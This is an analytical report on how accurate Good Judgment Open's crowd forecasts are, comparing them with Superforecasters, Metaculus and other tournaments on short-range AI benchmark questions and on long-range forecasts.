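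The winning formula gave more weight to people with better track records, more expertise and stronger psychological test results. It then "extremized" the average, moving it away from 50%. Averages tend to be too cautious because each person has only part of the available information. The setting that Atanasov and colleagues used for ordinary teams turns an average of 70% into 78%. The researchers picked the winning formula after seeing the results, which can exaggerate its advantage, but several other formulas came within 2% of its accuracy.

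A weighted formula helps less when the pool has no elite forecasters. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, it lowered the ordinary teams' error by 11%, from 0.228 to 0.203, which closed about 40% of the gap to the elite teams' simple average. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the Project's best algorithms beat a control group's simple average by 60%. But the control group's members worked alone and had no training, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms.

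Good Judgment's data scientist later compared the winning formula with a prediction market of only Superforecasters. On the same questions in the tournament's last season, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The formula also drew on Superforecasters' forecasts, and it probably did well partly because it gave them heavy weight. In Atanasov and colleagues' study, ordinary teams, which had no Superforecasters, scored 0.203 that season, compared with 0.173 for the Superforecaster market.

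A weighted formula would therefore probably make GJ Open's crowd forecast more accurate, but it is unlikely to close the whole gap. The average GJ Open user in Karvetski's sample answered fewer than three questions, far too few to show whose forecasts deserve extra weight. The Project's ordinary forecasters may also have been a stronger group to begin with. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, completed about an hour of training and received a gift certificate of up to $250 if they made at least 25 forecasts in a season.

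### GJ Open as a recruiting ground

Good Judgment Inc recruits from GJ Open. Hatch (2026), writing for the company in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, says that people must forecast on at least 100 GJ Open questions before it will consider them. The site may therefore lose some of the people a weighted formula would favour, unless they keep forecasting there.

Good Judgment selects new Superforecasters each autumn, according to its recruitment page, as quoted in Bayesian's *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* The company looks most closely at users' average accuracy per closed question, but also at the quality of their comments and how well they get along with others. Successful candidates then serve a three-month probation. Good Judgment has nearly 200 Superforecasters, compared with more than 100,000 GJ Open users.

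Requiring 100 questions reduces the role of luck. If questions are independent, an average over 100 of them is about a third as noisy as an average over 12, the number in the challenge where Lewis placed in the top 0.1%. In the original tournament, about 70% of first-year superforecasters kept that status the next year, according to Slate Star Codex, which also suggests that top scores reflected more than luck. Forecasters below the elite level were less consistent. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between their accuracy rankings in one season and the next, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

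The process can still miss accurate forecasters. Someone who forecasts very well but answers only 30 questions a year needs more than three years to qualify, and someone who rarely explains their forecasts may never be chosen.

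## What does the record say about long-range and AI questions?

GJ Open's accuracy record comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Kotamraju and Blanco's questions stayed open for a median of 59 days and a maximum of 475, and Karvetski's averaged 214 days. A question about whether advanced AI will arrive within ten years may take about 3,650 days to resolve, roughly 60 times the 59-day median and eight times the 475-day maximum.

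GJ Open does not appear to have asked when general AI will arrive. Its longest AI questions seem to run for about a year. One of them, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), opened in November 2025 and asked about a public leaderboard a year later. Metaculus asks for the date of the first general AI, and about 1,900 people have answered. Good Judgment Inc has also worked on such dates, but with its Superforecasters rather than GJ Open's crowd. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company that included forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will be developed.

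The evidence on how the GJ Open crowd would do on such questions is therefore indirect. It consists of the crowd's short-range AI forecasts and other people's longer-range ones.

### GJ Open's resolved AI questions

Six AI questions on Good Judgment Open that resolved in 2025 have a published final crowd forecast. Two concern the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract reasoning puzzles. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked for the winning score, and *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) asked who would win. The other four concern Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a crowdsourced leaderboard of language models. Two of these asked which organization would rank first. Good Judgment Open opened one in 2024 and another in 2025, the second for the drug company Roche. The last two, *Among the best (highest ranked)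 large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2024) and its 2025 successor, asked where Elon Musk's company xAI would rank.

The scores below are plain sums of squared errors over all the answers and can range from 0 to 2. "Equal odds" is the score for giving every answer the same probability.

| Question | Days open | Forecasters | Final forecast for the right answer | Final score | Equal odds |
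|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, winning score | 109 | 17 | 54% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| ARC Prize, winner | 109 | 23 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| xAI's rank, April 2025 | 182 | 41 | 25% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| xAI's rank, October 2025 | 182 | 45 | 95% | 0.003 | 0.80 |
| Top organization, September 2025 | 118 | 128 | 84% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Top organization, November 2025 | 343 | 67 | 93% | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The crowd's favorite answer was right on four of six questions. When forecasting the ARC Prize winner, the crowd gave OpenAI 29% and the correct answer, "Another organization", 28%. In April 2025, it thought xAI would most likely place fourth, but xAI came third.

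Under ordered-bin scoring, the crowd's forecast of the ARC Prize's winning score gets about 0.04 instead of 0.31, because most of the probability outside the correct bin was in the next bin up. Equal odds would have scored 0.20. On xAI's rank in April, the crowd scored 0.16 by the same method, only a little better than the 0.20 for equal odds.

Six questions are too few to judge the crowd's accuracy on AI, and they aren't independent. Two depend on one contest and four on one leaderboard, where Google came first in both September and November. Each of the six also drew fewer forecasters than the average for GJ Open's older questions, which is about 155 to 160. The question on the ARC Prize's winning score received 50 forecasts, so a crowd forecast based on the latest 40% would use only about 20 of them.

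### How much do final forecasts flatter the crowd?

All the scores in the table come from the crowd's last forecast. The best users' Relative Brier Scores show that the crowd did much worse earlier on. A Brier score cannot be below zero, so if a user's relative score is −0.89, the benchmark must have averaged at least 0.89 on the days that the user had a forecast.

That was the top user's score on the ARC Prize winner question. Over those days, either the crowd or the median user did worse than equal odds, depending on which benchmark the site uses. The same reasoning gives an average of at least 0.46 for the September leaderboard question and 0.52 for the November one, compared with final scores of 0.04 and 0.01.

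In an earlier question in the series, Good Judgment Open asked which organization would rank first on 16 May 2025. At one point the crowd gave OpenAI 57% and no other organization more than 14%. Google was first on 21 May, according to Good Judgment Open's follow-up question, with a model whose name includes the date 6 May, so it probably also led on the 16th. If it did, the crowd's forecast at that point would score about 1.1, much worse than the 0.80 for giving every option equal odds.

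Late news can account for most of a forecast's apparent accuracy. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) asked about the rankings on 12 December 2025. Shortly before the question closed, the crowd put the probability at 96%, up from about 74% a month earlier, before Google released Gemini 3. If the answer was yes, that change improved the crowd's score from 0.13 to 0.003. People forecasting AI in the 2030s won't have comparable late news until then.

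Two more pending questions close on 18 December 2026. Both use Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) has seven bins, from under 40% to 75% or more. *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) asks who will hold the top score. When the questions opened in February, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%. Because it has bins for the score, the first question is a better test of whether the crowd can predict the pace of progress than the second, but it will provide only one result, over ten months.

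### How well have other forecasters predicted AI progress?

Metaculus ran a larger test, with prize money, on 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible range gets zero, and higher is better. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's resolved numerical questions.

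The crowd underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy on questions with longer horizons, but this is weak evidence about distant forecasts. Prieto mostly compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years, because the longest questions had not resolved. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score ran from −0.002 to 0.002, apparently per day of horizon. Over a year, the lower end would mean a loss of about 0.7, which is the crowd's entire advantage over chance.

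Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI measures. The first three are test scores, and the last is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

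| AI measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI don't reflect poor forecasting in general. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate every technology.

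Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend. A crowd's AI forecasts should therefore be compared with a trend line as well as with equal odds.

More recent forecasts of benchmarks were closer to the actual results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents were recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

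| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
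| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this group, which expected fast progress, underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting value caused part of that error. But many respondents expected revenue to at most triple, and tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion.

In all three datasets, the usual error on benchmark questions was to expect too little progress. The GJ Open crowd leaned too high on the ARC Prize's winning score, putting 32% probability above the correct bin and 15% below it, but that is only one question.

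### Forecasts five to 25 years ahead

Direct evidence on very long horizons is rare. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. They estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders, including secessions.

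The table compares their average error, on the 0–1 scale, with that of a rule that gives every country the overall rate of change for that period. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known those rates in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Forecasters | Overall-rate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 |
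| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters were less accurate when predicting further ahead, but they still did better than the rule. At ten years, their error was about 44% lower than the rule's on nuclear status and 36% lower on borders. At 25 years, it was roughly 30% and 12% lower.

Expertise helped only on nuclear status, where nuclear specialists had about 40% less error than other forecasters over all horizons. Border specialists did no better than others at forecasting borders. Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where a simple average slightly outperformed a more complex formula. That is encouraging for GJ Open, whose crowd forecast is also a simple average.

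However, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. Only three countries' nuclear status changed. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. AI has changed much faster than national borders, so a method that works when most things stay the same may not work for AI.

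### Does short-range skill carry over?

Tetlock and colleagues contrast skeptics and meliorists on long-range forecasting. Skeptics argue that small, unforeseeable events compound until such forecasting is futile. Meliorists argue that accuracy fades at different speeds on different topics, so a good forecasting record keeps some of its value. Giving that record no weight, they say, requires certainty that some break with the past has made it uninformative.

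Some forecasting skills, such as combining yearly risks correctly, should matter over any time horizon. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. The nuclear specialists, who were the more accurate forecasters, also came closest to the correct formula.

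Technology may follow regular patterns that politics lacks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, points out that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been strikingly regular.

Slow feedback is one reason to doubt that skill carries over to long-range questions. GJ Open users usually learn within months whether they were right, whereas someone forecasting AI in 2040 has to wait until then. Scoring people on nearer milestones to decide whom to trust about the distant future hasn't helped to settle disagreements so far. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of risks by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. These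 results don't rule out that short-range skill is useful at long range.

AGI can also arrive only once, so if one crowd gives it a 20% chance by 2035 and another gives it 60%, the outcome will favor one of them without showing which was better calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

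Researchers can get around this by pooling long-range forecasts on many subjects, as Tetlock and colleagues did with dozens of countries. But one rare event can still reverse a ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, and would have scored worse if one had.

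Forecasters also disagree about what they are predicting. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that skill on clear-cut tournament questions may not carry over to messier real-world ones.

Precise wording solves part of this problem, and GJ Open has years of practice at it. But over many years, the source used to resolve even a precise question can change. GJ Open's AI questions refer to the same leaderboard as LMSYS, Chatbot Arena, LMArena and Arena, all in questions opened within two years of one another. When the leaderboard's website changed in May 2025, GJ Open had to issue new instructions for questions already open. The Persuasion Tournament handled this difficulty in one question by leaving the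 judgment to a person, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

Incentives to be accurate also weaken when scores are decades away, and they are imperfect even on short questions. In early 2016, GJ Open users forecast whether Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In a discussion on the site, one superforecaster defended a forecast of 8%, when others were at 60% or more, and admitted that part of it was "playing the game". AlphaGo won, which gives an 8% forecast a score of 1.69 on the 0–2 scale, compared with 0.32 for a 60% forecast. Organizers can pay for accuracy on the parts of a long question that resolve early, but that may not be enough. The Metaculus tournament offered prizes, and its crowd still did worse than usual.

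Thin participation may be the easiest problem to fix. AI questions can draw large crowds, as Metaculus's AGI question shows. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its Generative Pre-trained Transformer model* drew 176 forecasters, while older questions on that platform averaged 60. A very large crowd may not be necessary, since Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on questions that drew 25 to 100 people. GJ Open's two ARC Prize questions drew 17 and 23, just below that range.
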